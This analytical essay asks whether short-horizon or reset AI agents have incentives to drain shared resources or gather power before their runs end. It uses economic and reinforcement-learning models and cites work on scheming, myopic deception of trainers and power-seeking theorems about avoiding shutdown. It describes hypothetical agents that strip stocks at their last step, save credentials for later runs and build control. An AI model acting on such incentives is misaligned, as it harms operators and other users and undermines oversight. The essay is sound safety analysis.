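# Whether short-horizon or frequently reset AI agents have an incentive to extract resources before they end

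## What do short horizon, reset and extraction mean here?

Many AI agents (programs that pursue a task through a series of actions) have a known end, because they run for a fixed number of steps or their operators wipe and restart them on a schedule. Such an agent might have an incentive to take what resources it can before then, as officials are often suspected of doing in the last months of a term. Or it might have less reason than a long-lived agent to take anything, because it couldn't use what it took afterwards. Which of these holds depends on what the agent's objective counts and on what remains once the run stops.

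The economist Mancur Olson analyzed the human case in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He started from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. They taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. Olson wanted to explain why people would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

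Olson argues that a thief who stays has a share in whatever his victims produce next year. A roving bandit takes all he can, regardless of what the place will yield later. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles and keeps other bandits out collects more in total by taking only part of each harvest. He also gains by providing order and other public goods, as long as these raise the income he taxes. Olson calls the ruler's stake in what his subjects produce an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income gains by spending on public goods until the last unit spent raises that income by three. McGuire and Olson later formalized the argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). In their model, the same stake limits the ruler's theft and leads him to pay for public goods.

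The settled bandit takes less than a plunderer would, but he still sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Olson thinks the Bourbon and Habsburg kings did this. Such a ruler spends much of the money on armies and on acquiring larger domains.

How long a ruler expects to last determines which sort of bandit he is. In Olson's account, an autocrat "only concerned about getting through the next year" gains by seizing any asset worth more in total than the tax it yields that year. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. A ruler with five years left would collect only 40 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the mill. A ruler with twenty years left would collect 160, so he gains more by taxing it. The short-lived ruler also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. Olson uses the same reasoning to explain why subjects wished their king a long life and put up with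 dynasties, since a king who cares about his heirs plans further ahead. Elected leaders complicate any simple rule about tenure. Their terms may be shorter than the typical autocrat's, as Olson admits, but they cannot simply seize the mill because courts and contracts outlast them.

*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection also matters for AI, because an agent's incentives depend on what earns it reward as well as on its horizon, which only sets when rewards count. An agent whose reward has nothing to do with a stock of resources gains nothing by emptying it, however soon its run ends.

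### Episodes, horizons and discount factors

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one bounded run, at the end of which the training program totals the reward. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in the agent's objective. It can be shorter than the episode, as when an objective counts only the next ten steps of a thousand-step run. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "finite horizon problem" only for episodes of fixed and known length. A conversation with a chatbot is an episode without a fixed length, because either side may end it early.

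The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. The agent's objective is then the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Take an agent that must commit itself at the outset to one of two plans. A steady plan pays 4, 4 and 4 over three steps, and a grabbing plan pays 9 at once and then nothing. With γ at 0.9 the steady plan is worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84 and beats the 9. With γ at 0.5 it is worth 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and loses. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.72. Cutting the horizon has the same effect without any discounting: if only the first two steps count, the steady plan is worth 8, and the agent does better to grab. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the survey calls such an agent completely myopic.

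An uncertain ending works like a discount on future rewards. In the survey's interpretation of γ, the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, so an agent with a γ of 0.9 can expect to run for about ten steps. Olson's insecure ruler is in the same position, because he has no fixed date of departure but knows that a coup may come in any year.

The last step matters most for extraction. By the survey's convention, the return is zero from the terminal step onwards. Such an objective therefore gives the same score whether the agent leaves a store full or empty, unless the designer adds a terminal value, which is a value for the state the agent leaves at its last step. The equal score does not itself give the agent a reason to empty the store, which has to come from reward that emptying it earns before the run ends.

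### Four kinds of reset

"Reset" means returning something to a starting state. The survey describes three things that change as an agent runs: the state of the environment, the agent's internal state, and the parameters of its policy. A language model's internal state is mostly the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Its parameters are its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. An operator can return any of these three to an earlier point, or can replace the model.

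| What the operator resets | What survives | Damage to the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The weights, and the agent's memory unless someone clears that too | Gone |
| The memory or context | The weights, the environment, and any notes or files stored outside the context | Stays |
| The weights, to an earlier version | The environment, stored files, and any context the operator keeps | Stays |
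| The whole model, by replacing it with a new one | The environment, and whatever files and accounts the operator hands on | Stays, for a different model to deal with |

In textbook reinforcement learning, "reset" usually means resetting the environment. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) quotes the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, in which each episode ends in a terminal state, followed by "a reset to a standard starting state" or to a random draw from a set of them. The agent typically clears its own internal state as well but keeps its weights, which is how it learns from one episode to the next. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual assumption that one episode does not affect the environment dynamics of the next.

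If the environment resets fully between episodes, an agent cannot extract resources, in the strict sense, from later episodes. A simulated driver can burn all its fuel in one episode without leaving less for the next, because the next starts with a full tank. But the reset erases both the damage and any signal that it occurred, so a policy trained this way could behave the same way in a setting where nobody refills the tank.

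When a language-model agent works on real files and servers, a reset usually clears its memory but leaves the files and servers as they are. VentureBeat quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Engineers work around this in ways that make it less clear when an agent ends. Anthropic describes a context reset, which clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a structured note giving the previous agent's state and the next steps. In compaction, by contrast, a summary replaces the earlier part of the conversation and the same agent continues. A handoff note passes information to the next agent, but it does not by itself give the first agent a stake in what happens to the second. That depends on whether the first agent's objective counts anything the second one receives.

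### Using up and building up

Extraction here means taking value now in a way that leaves less for whoever comes after or imposes losses on others. An agent that deletes another team's files to make room for its own is extracting, but one that uses all of its own allotted computing budget is not.

People use the phrase "grabbing resources" for both using up a stock and building up control. An agent uses up a stock when it turns what is already within reach into reward, for example by draining a shared budget or running a machine until it breaks. It gains immediately, and the harm comes later. An agent builds up control when it acquires things that will be useful later, such as passwords, extra accounts, influence over the people in charge, or copies of itself on other machines. This takes effort and risks discovery before it brings any gain. A shorter horizon cuts off later effects, which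 makes using up a stock more attractive by removing the harm from the agent's calculation, and building up control less attractive by removing the gain.

Olson's bandits show both effects. The roving bandit plunders a territory but does not seize and govern it, because the return on governing would come after he has left. The settled bandit stops plundering, but he acquires a state and builds up an army. Lengthening an agent's horizon to stop it from plundering could likewise give it a reason to accumulate power.

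Whether a horizon is "short" depends on how soon an action produces a benefit. Eight hours is a long horizon for an agent that can use a stolen password within ten minutes, so building up control may score well even if the agent's objective counts nothing after the run. The same eight hours are too short for an investment that yields nothing until next month.

### Incentive and disposition

An agent has an extraction incentive when extracting resources would score higher under its objective, in its situation, than the alternatives, whether or not the agent does it. A disposition is what a trained model tends to do. The two can differ because training shapes a model through the rewards it happened to receive and does not install the objective in it as a goal.

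Even the incentive can be hard to identify. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or one chat with a user, with reward at the end. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. Developers choose the intuitive episode, but they may not know what the incentivized episode is, since it depends on the details of the training algorithm.

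Carlsmith's example is a small model of extraction. Each day an agent can take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. Krueger and colleagues tested this on simple agents in 2020. As Carlsmith reports the results, plain policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, produced agents that took the +1. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's worth, sometimes did not, even in a version that ignored all reward from later days. Of five Q-learning agents in one plot, three learned to take and two learned to give almost 90% of the time. A form of population-based training, in which an outer process selects among whole agents, also favoured giving. Agents with the same declared one-day episode therefore treated their successors in opposite ways, which shows that the declared length of an episode does not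 by itself determine whether an agent extracts. These were toy agents in a two-choice game, so the results are only weak evidence about large models.

The goal a model learns can also have a different time horizon from the episodes it was trained on. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn to want coins within ten minutes or over all time, and if both goals earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favour either. He compares this to evolution, which never selected for consequences a trillion years away but still produced some people who care about them. Developers may also want the model to have the longer-term goal. Carlsmith distinguishes training on long but bounded episodes from using short episodes to create a model that optimises over long periods, and he thinks both affect how likely a model is to end up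 with goals that extend past the episode.

### The two theses

The extraction thesis is that short-lived agents will take more, because harms that come after the last step don't count in the agent's objective, even though they affect the next run, other users, or the person who deployed the agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) makes a related point about delegation, that an agent's incentives can diverge from its human principal's when the two face different resource constraints. The no-stake thesis is that short-lived agents will take less, because resources are mostly useful for what they make possible later, and an agent whose objective stops at the end of the run has no later use for them. In this respect the agent differs from an official who leaves office rich and can still enjoy the money.

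Stated this way, the theses conflict less than their supporters might suppose, since the extraction thesis is strongest for stocks within reach and the no-stake thesis is strongest for control that takes a long time to bring benefits. But they still make different predictions. An agent would support the extraction thesis if it drew down a shared stock faster when its end was near and known than when the end was distant or hidden, with everything else the same. The experimenter would also have to rule out an innocent deadline effect, because an agent hurrying to finish its job uses more of everything. An agent would support the no-stake thesis if it stopped seeking access with slow benefits as its horizon shrank, and left idle resources alone at the last step when it had nothing to gain by taking them.

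If a model kept acquiring access it could not use before its run ended, that would be evidence against the no-stake thesis as a guide to real systems, though not against the arithmetic. The arithmetic may also be incomplete. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes ways in which an agent with a time-limited objective might still act for the future. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 now but reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent sure that it is at step 5 presses the button. An agent unsure of its step does better to refrain, on purely short-term grounds, if it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is above one in ten. The uncertainty protects later agents in this example, but the essay also describes a more worrying case, in which a small chance of deployment with a vast expected benefit gives a supposedly myopic agent a reason to deceive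 its trainers.

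## When is it optimal for a short-horizon agent to use up what it finds?

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows when the extraction thesis holds. An agent has access to a stock that starts at its maximum of 100 units. At each step the agent harvests as much as it likes and earns reward equal to the harvest. Whatever it leaves grows by 10% before the next step, up to the maximum. Fish in a lake behave roughly like this. So does the patience of people on a mailing list, which wears out if an agent sends too many messages and recovers if the agent holds off.

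An agent with one step takes all 100. Anything it left would grow, but only after its reward had stopped counting.

An agent with five steps and no discounting preserves most of the stock until the last step, then takes everything. Backward induction, which means working back from the last step, gives this plan. At the fifth step the agent is in the same position as the one-step agent, so it takes everything. At the fourth, each unit it leaves grows to 1.1 units by the fifth, up to the cap of 100. A remainder of 90.91 is enough to reach the cap, so the agent takes the other 9.09. The same reasoning applies to the first three steps. The agent therefore takes 9.09 four times and then 100, for a total of 136.4. Taking the whole stock at the start would have earned only 100, and taking 9.09 at all five steps would have earned 45.5.

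A manager who never leaves takes 9.09 at every step, since that is the largest harvest the stock can replace. Over 100 steps this comes to 909, and the stock is full again afterwards.

The five-step agent and the permanent manager act identically for the first four steps, so someone watching those steps could not tell which was in charge and would have no warning that the agent would strip the stock at the fifth. A longer run only postpones the stripping. An agent with 100 steps takes 9.09 at each of the first 99 and 100 at the last, for a total of 1,000. The last step provides a tenth of its total reward, compared with nearly three quarters for the five-step agent, but both agents leave the stock empty.

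If twenty five-step agents manage the same stock one after another, the first harvests 136.4 and leaves nothing. If nobody restores the stock, the other nineteen harvest nothing, because 10% growth on zero is zero. The twenty agents then harvest 136.4 in total, in the time the permanent manager would have harvested 909.

If an operator instead refills the stock to 100 after each agent finishes, all twenty agents earn 136.4 each, or 2,727 in total, compared with 909 before. But the operator has added 1,900 units, so the net yield is 827, which is less than 909. In a simulator the refill uses no real resources, so this difference doesn't matter. Where the refill takes real money or somebody's working time, the agents' scores overstate what they have produced.

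### Why a long plan changes only near its end

The pattern of maintaining a resource steadily and changing course only near the end also appears well outside this model. In 1958 Paul Samuelson and his co-authors compared a plan for long-run economic growth to a road trip (quoted at length in Trélat and Zuazua, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, 2025). A driver with far to go will make a detour to reach the turnpike, or toll highway, because the faster travel makes up for the extra distance. On a short trip the driver may never use it. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) adds that the driver stays on the highway for most of the journey and leaves it at the end.

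The turnpike property expresses this mathematically. Over a long enough horizon, the best plan keeps the system near one steady state most of the time, whatever state the system starts in. That steady state is the best one to maintain permanently.

Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise form of it for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance between the best plan and the steady state is at most a constant times

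e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where ν is a positive number, and the constant is scaled by how far the required starting and finishing points lie from the steady state. The first term fades as the plan gets going and the second grows only as the end approaches. Neither ν nor the constant depends on T. Making the plan ten times longer therefore stretches the middle and leaves the final phase about as short as it was.

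The harvesting model doesn't meet the assumptions of that theorem, but its solution follows the same pattern more exactly. In the steady state, the stock returns to 100 at every step, and the departure from it takes exactly one step, however long the run is.

The rest of Samuelson's comparison appears when the stock starts depleted, say at 50. An agent with 100 steps harvests nothing for seven steps while the stock recovers, then settles into taking 9.09 per step. An agent with five steps also waits, but its run ends before the stock gets near the cap. It invests by harvesting nothing for four steps, then takes the whole stock of 73.2 at the fifth.

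A planner with a finite horizon may overuse a resource near the end, as in a fishery problem from 1973 that Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) solve in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*. The fish density grows on its own and falls with the fishing rate, and the planner balances the yield against costs. They solve the problem from a low, a middling and a high starting density, each with a slightly different horizon. In every case, the planner brings the fish to the same steady density, holds it there, and then fishes harder than the stock can sustain until time runs out.

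Faulwasser and Grüne trace the departure to a mismatch between what an extra fish is worth during the plan and what it is worth at the end. While the plan is on the turnpike, an extra fish is valuable to the planner because of what it will contribute later. At the final moment its value is zero, unless the planner has set a terminal value. A plan that rewards a large final stock strongly enough departs in the opposite direction and lets the fish recover. Faulwasser and Grüne also show that a plan can leave the steady state because it has to finish at a prescribed density. A change of behaviour near the end is therefore not by itself evidence of extraction.

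Their account of model predictive control, a standard engineering method, adds a distinction that matters for AI agents, between planning only a few steps ahead and ending after a few steps. The controller computes the best plan over a short window, carries out only the first part, then moves the window forward and computes again. In the harvesting model, a controller with a five-step window always plans to strip the stock at the fifth step, but it takes only 9.09 before it replans, so it never carries out that part of the plan. A two-step window is also long enough to preserve the stock indefinitely, but a one-step window empties it.

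An agent with five steps left therefore has an incentive to extract resources at a predictable moment. In this model, an agent that always looks five steps ahead has no such incentive unless its planning window shrinks as a known end approaches.

### How much discounting does it take?

An agent with no end date can still have reason to use up the stock if it discounts later reward. A unit it leaves becomes 1.1 units at the next step, which are worth 1.1γ now with a discount factor of γ. Leaving the unit is better if 1.1γ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.909. Below that, the agent does best to take everything at once. Waiting longer doesn't help, because a unit left for k steps is worth (1.1γ)^k now, which shrinks as k grows when 1.1γ is below 1.

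The table compares taking all 100 immediately with taking 9.09 at every step for ever. The steady plan is worth 9.09/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Present value of leaving one unit for a step | Present value of the steady plan | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 45.5 | Take 100 now |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 90.9 | Take 100 now |
| 0.95 | 1.045 | 181.8 | Take 9.09 each step |
| 0.99 | 1.089 | 909 | Take 9.09 each step |

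At the threshold, the steady plan is worth 100, so the agent is indifferent between it and taking the whole stock immediately. A chance of being cut off works like a discount, so an undiscounted agent also takes everything immediately if its chance of ending at each step is more than one in eleven.

So an agent that may run forever can use up the stock sooner than one that knows it has only five steps. With a γ of 0.90, the first empties the stock on arrival, while the second leaves it alone until its last step. The length of the run and the weight on later reward (γ) are separate settings, so extending the run without raising γ may not change the agent's behavior.

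The threshold is higher for resources that grow more slowly, so these are the most likely to be used up. For a stock that grows at a rate g per step, the threshold is 1/(1 + g). If a stock doubles every step, the agent will leave it to grow for any γ above 0.5. If it grows by 2%, γ must be above about 0.98. If it doesn't grow at all, any discounting favours taking it now.

Economists usually write the comparison with a discount rate, the return needed to make up for waiting for a later reward. A γ of 0.909 corresponds to a discount rate of 10%, the same as the growth rate in the model. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) gives the rule for a smoother model, where each extra unit harvested at one time is worth less than the one before and the growth from an extra unit of stock depends on how large the stock already is. In that model, the optimal harvest rises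 over time while that extra growth exceeds the discount rate and declines when it is below the discount rate. The sudden switch from 9.09 to 100 occurs in the harvesting model because the reward for a unit is always 1 and its growth is always 10% until the cap.

Random growth can also change the threshold. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) studies a manager who maximises long-run average yield without discounting. The best policy never depletes the population, as with the permanent manager above. But the paper also quotes a warning that when growth is random and the manager discounts, immediate harvesting to extinction is often the most profitable choice, even at discount rates below the critical value in models without randomness. A γ slightly above 0.909 would therefore give little protection to a real stock whose growth varies from year to year.

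### Clark's argument about profitable extinction

In 1973 Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, applied this kind of reasoning to whales and fish. Economists had concentrated on competition between fishers, who have no reason to leave a fish that a rival will catch. Clark argued that a sole owner might also destroy the stock. He wrote in *Science* that such an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in University of Washington, *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007). He published a second article that year, *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). According to Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, Clark's work provided the framework for most later analysis of the subject.

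Clark's condition, quoted in Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, is that maximising present value leads to extinction whenever the discount rate exceeds twice the population's maximum reproductive potential. This is close to the threshold above, but with an extra factor of two. Clark's example was the blue whale, whose reproductive potential was about 10% a year, so the discount rate would have to exceed 20%. An owner who can earn more than that elsewhere does better to sell the whales and invest the money.

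The doubling arises because harvesting is free in the model above, whereas whalers spend money on each catch and spend less when whales are plentiful. A whale left in the sea benefits its owner by breeding and by making the other whales cheaper to find. In the borderline case, where the last whale is worth only just what it costs to catch, the saving on costs is as large as the gain from breeding, so the discount rate has to exceed the two combined. The result also requires the last whales to be worth catching.

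That proviso became the main objection. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) examined two tuna stocks in the western and central Pacific, and the northern tiger prawn and the orange roughy in Australia. In all four fisheries, the stock that earned the largest discounted profit was bigger than the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch. This held even for the slow-growing orange roughy, which Clark's reasoning would seem to put most at risk. According to the University of Washington account, this is because boats needed 20 to 30% less effort to bring in the same or a slightly smaller catch once the fish reached their target abundance, and because profits turn negative as fish grow scarce, long before the last one is gone. *Maximum economic yield* (Grafton, Kompas and colleagues, 2010) included cases where the discount rate exceeded the growth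 rate and still found the profit-maximising stock to be a sustainable target over a wide range of assumptions.

Even the one-step agent would leave some of the stock if each unit cost more to catch as the stock shrank. Suppose catching a unit costs 20 divided by the current size of the stock. The cost then rises from 0.2 when the stock is full to 1 when 20 units remain. Each unit earns a reward of 1, so the agent stops there. It still takes 80 units, but it leaves its successor 20, from which the stock can grow back to full in 17 steps.

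The fishery results hold because fish are hard to find when few are left, so whether those results are reassuring about AI agents depends on the resource. Many digital resources don't get harder to use up as they run low. Deleting the last file on a disk takes no more effort than deleting the first, and the last dollar in an account is as easy to spend as any other.

Struben has a different objection, that people cite Clark's calculation as a description of behaviour. The calculation assumes an owner who understands the population and pursues profit with perfect consistency. Struben points to Erling Moxnes's experiments on fisheries and reindeer herding, in which people kept overexploiting the resource, and he attributes much of this kind of mismanagement to misread feedback and delays. Someone can run down a stock without the incentive Clark identified, by misjudging how fast it grows, and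 presumably an AI agent could make the same mistake.

### What has to be true for the incentive to exist

The end of a run gives an agent an incentive to extract resources only if the agent can run down a stock of them, taking more earns reward within its horizon, and its objective doesn't count the later loss. All three conditions hold for the five-step agent at its last step.

The five-step agent holds back during its first four steps because it would bear the loss at the next step. The stock and the reward for harvesting are the same at the last step, but the loss then falls after the agent's horizon, so the agent doesn't count it. Placing a terminal value on the remaining stock can give the agent a reason to hold back at the last step too.

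An agent with a long horizon can also have reason to use up a resource if it shares that resource with others. Suppose two agents share the stock, neither will ever leave, and each expects to get half of whatever is there at the next step. If an agent leaves a unit behind, the unit grows to 1.1, but the agent expects to get only 0.55 of it. Each therefore does better to take the unit now, even with no discounting. Hilborn makes a similar point about fisheries in the University of Washington article, where he says that maximising profit protects the fish only if fishers have a secure share of the catch and don't have to race each other for it. If an agent drains a shared resource near the end of its run, an experimenter would therefore have to check whether it does so just as fast when it has plenty of time left and expects other users to get there first.

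There may also be no stock to run down. If a service grants an agent 10 units at each step and cancels whatever it doesn't use, the agent uses all 10 at every step, including the last, and whoever comes next still receives 10. Computing resources come in both forms. An idle processor hour can't be saved for later, while prepaid credits remain until someone spends them. Heavy use of processor time is therefore no sign of extraction, even at the end of a run. Limiting the rate of withdrawal has a similar effect when there is a stock. If the agent can draw at most 9.09 units per step, its final step depletes the stock no more than its first.

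Many ordinary tasks do not meet the remaining condition, that taking more must increase the agent's reward. Suppose an agent has to repair a fault that takes 5 units to fix, and the reward is the same however many units it uses. A one-step agent has no reason to take more than 5. The 95 it leaves grow back to the cap, so a thousand such agents in a row would do no harm, even though none of them gives any weight to the future.

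Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found something similar in a general economic model that doesn't assume benefits rise in proportion to the harvest. Extinction could still be optimal when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential, but only if the initial stock was small. A large enough stock might survive even an infinite interest rate, at which the future counts for nothing. The repair agents show why the initial size matters. If each takes 5 units, a stock of 55 holds steady, because the 50 units that remain grow back to 55, and a larger stock grows. A stock of 50 shrinks slowly at first and is gone after 26 agents, even though none of them takes more than its task requires.

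Uncertainty about success is one of two things that can bring the incentive back in a task that seems to offer nothing for taking more. Suppose extra units go into checking the repair, and every 10 units halve the chance that it fails. The repair works 96.9% of the time with 50 units and 99.9% with 100. An agent with one step and no penalty for what it uses should take all 100, because the second 50 raise its chance of success by three percentage points. The reward for finishing has an upper limit, but taking more always brings the expected reward a little closer to it.

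An agent also gains by taking extra units if its score falls with time and those units speed up the work. Designers who add a bonus for speed may not realize that it can also reward using up shared resources.

When taking more earns nothing, the agent is only indifferent between taking the surplus and leaving it. A small penalty for each unit taken makes the agent prefer to leave it.

The gain also has to arrive before the agent's horizon ends. If we change the model so that the reward for each harvest arrives one step later, as when an agent has to sell what it gathers, the one-step agent has no reason to take anything. The five-step agent strips the stock at its fourth step and ignores whatever it could gather at the fifth.

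## When does a short horizon remove the reason to gather resources?

Control over machines, accounts or people usually takes time to acquire and is useful only afterwards. Suppose an agent can either do ordinary work, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or build control, which earns nothing for 10 steps and then 3 per step. Over H steps, ordinary work earns H, while building control earns 3(H − 10) if H is more than 10 and nothing otherwise. Building control therefore earns more only when the horizon is longer than 15 steps.

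| Horizon in steps | Reward from ordinary work | Reward from building control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 270 |

Making control more valuable hardly changes this for an agent with a ten-step horizon. Even if control gave a reward of 1,000 per step, the agent would finish building just as rewards stopped counting. A designer who knows how long control takes to acquire can therefore rule out the incentive without knowing how much reward control would bring.

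Whether an agent has reason to gather resources depends on how many steps remain. An agent at the start of a 100-step run would begin building immediately, but if the chance to build came up with 12 steps left, it would do better to keep working.

In its strongest form, the no-stake thesis is that a short-lived agent should prefer not to seek power. Acquiring access takes effort, and someone may notice and stop the run. If the access brings no benefit before the run ends, the agent does strictly worse by trying to get it.

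Discounting has a similar effect on an agent with no fixed end. Doing ordinary work forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) and building control is worth 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so building is worth more when γ is above about 0.896. In the harvesting model, an agent needed a γ above 0.909 to leave the stock alone. An agent with a γ of 0.90 would therefore strip the stock and build control, which is the worst combination. If control took 20 steps to build, the threshold for building it would rise to about 0.947, and an agent with a γ of 0.93 would conserve the stock and ignore control. Whether any discount factor leads an agent to do both depends on how fast the stock regrows compared with how soon control increases reward.

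A short horizon does not remove the incentive to use control that already exists. A ten-step agent that finds a working administrator password can earn 3 per step from the start, for a total of 30 instead of 10. If an earlier run did half the work of gaining control and its files survive, a new run can finish in 5 steps and earn 3 in each of the remaining 5, for a total of 15. No ten-step agent would start that work for its own benefit, but agents can leave access behind during ordinary work, for example by saving a login in a configuration file. If an operator clears the memory but not the environment, each new run may need less work to gain control than the last.

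### How often is power worth having?

The example assumes that control yields three times as much as work. Whether it does depends on the agent's objective, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines how common such objectives are. The paper models the environment as a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states. The agent always knows the current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The paper considers only optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible.

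They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they draw a reward function R at random, work out the best that an agent could do from s, and average over the draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted reward available from s under R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front rescales the result to a single step's reward. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to a second state and stay there, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

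In their theorems, "most" refers to the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, for any reward function, at least as many shuffles strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. The two counts can be equal, but if the first action also offers an extra option that is uniquely best under some reward function, more shuffles strictly favour it in at least some cases.

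One of Turner and colleagues' results, about keeping options open, holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1. It applies when the futures available after one action include a step-for-step copy of the futures available after the other, and the agent has no other way into either set of states. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy.

A small example shows how the discount factor γ affects an agent's choice between two doors. The left door leads to a room where the agent stays for good. The right door leads to a room where it can either stay or move permanently to one further room. Each room gives its own fixed reward per step, a random number between 0 and 1. The right door offers a copy of the left door's option plus one more, so the conditions hold. The probability that the right door is better is 1/2 + γ/6.

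If we add a 10-step corridor with no reward behind the right door, every reward on that side arrives 10 steps later. The right side then no longer contains a copy of the left, so the result for all discount factors no longer applies. The chance that the right door is better falls to γ¹⁰(1/2 + γ/6).

| Discount factor | Chance that the right door is better | The same with a 10-step corridor |
|---|---|---|
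| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 65.0% | 22.7% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

When an agent gives up nothing to gain extra options, the odds favour gaining them as long as γ, the weight it puts on the future, is above 0. When the options take time to reach, the odds favour them only if γ is above about 0.972. An agent that cares little about the future will therefore still take power that it can reach without a detour.

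The paper's best-known conclusions, about resisting shutdown, are in the bottom row of that table. They concern average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a γ of 1. Such an agent doesn't mind a delay of any finite length. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an essay on the same line of work, explains that the routes to the final states therefore no longer have to match, and only the final states themselves matter. The theorem still requires that one set of long-run destinations contain a copy of the other, and that the two sets together share no states with any other destination that could be best for some reward function. Turner and colleagues derive from this that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular resting state. Shutdown is a resting state with no exit, so these policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost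 leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible destinations.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result for a toy environment from the original paper. Avoiding the dead end is now shown to be average-optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffles of any reward function, up from at least half. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it best for Pac-Man to die at once. Both figures again concern average reward.

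For values of γ just below 1, Turner and colleagues prove less. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close to 1. They leave open whether such actions also tend to be optimal there, and gaining POWER does not guarantee it. In one of their counterexamples, the action leading to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because the agent has to take a detour to reach that power. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 will accumulate resources at others' expense.

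So the theorem closest to the popular claim, that almost any goal gives an agent reason to avoid being switched off, covers the agents least like a short-lived one. It also doesn't deal directly with a known last step, because the paper defines value as a sum over unlimited steps. For a ten-step run, the 15-step calculation is a better guide. Turner and colleagues also caution that trained agents are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the state, and that designers don't pick reward functions by shuffling. These cautions apply at any horizon. They state that their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

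### Does training reward staying in existence?

The theorems assume an agent with a goal. K. Eric Drexler questions whether training produces such an agent. He has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single creature with ambitions, and in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services, with agents as one kind of product among others. His essay *The Resource Frame* (2026) bases the case on selection.

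Evolution selects whole organisms by whether they survive long enough to reproduce, so all of an animal's abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters according to how well they perform a task, and researchers keep the architectures and procedures that do this well. Drexler argues that no level of this process scores an individual system on whether it lasts. He compares the result to livestock breeding, which made cattle docile and productive but less able to live in the wild.

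Copies of a deployed model can share updates learned from each other's experience, so their knowledge persists without any one copy needing a drive to preserve itself. Drexler also thinks people misunderstand reward. During training, reward changes a system's parameters and isn't something the system collects as income. In his example, learning to win a game doesn't make a system want to keep playing it.

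If Drexler is right, the case for the no-stake thesis gets stronger, because a system with no drive to persist has no reason to gather resources for its own later use, however long it runs. But he also says that AI systems do pursue goals, and he accepts that the usual arguments for resource-seeking are correct for systems that really act on final goals. He claims that survival drives don't arise by default and that designers can build highly capable systems that stay bounded, but he doesn't claim that capable systems are automatically safe. A few such designs would be enough to refute the view that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, though they wouldn't settle whether companies will choose them.

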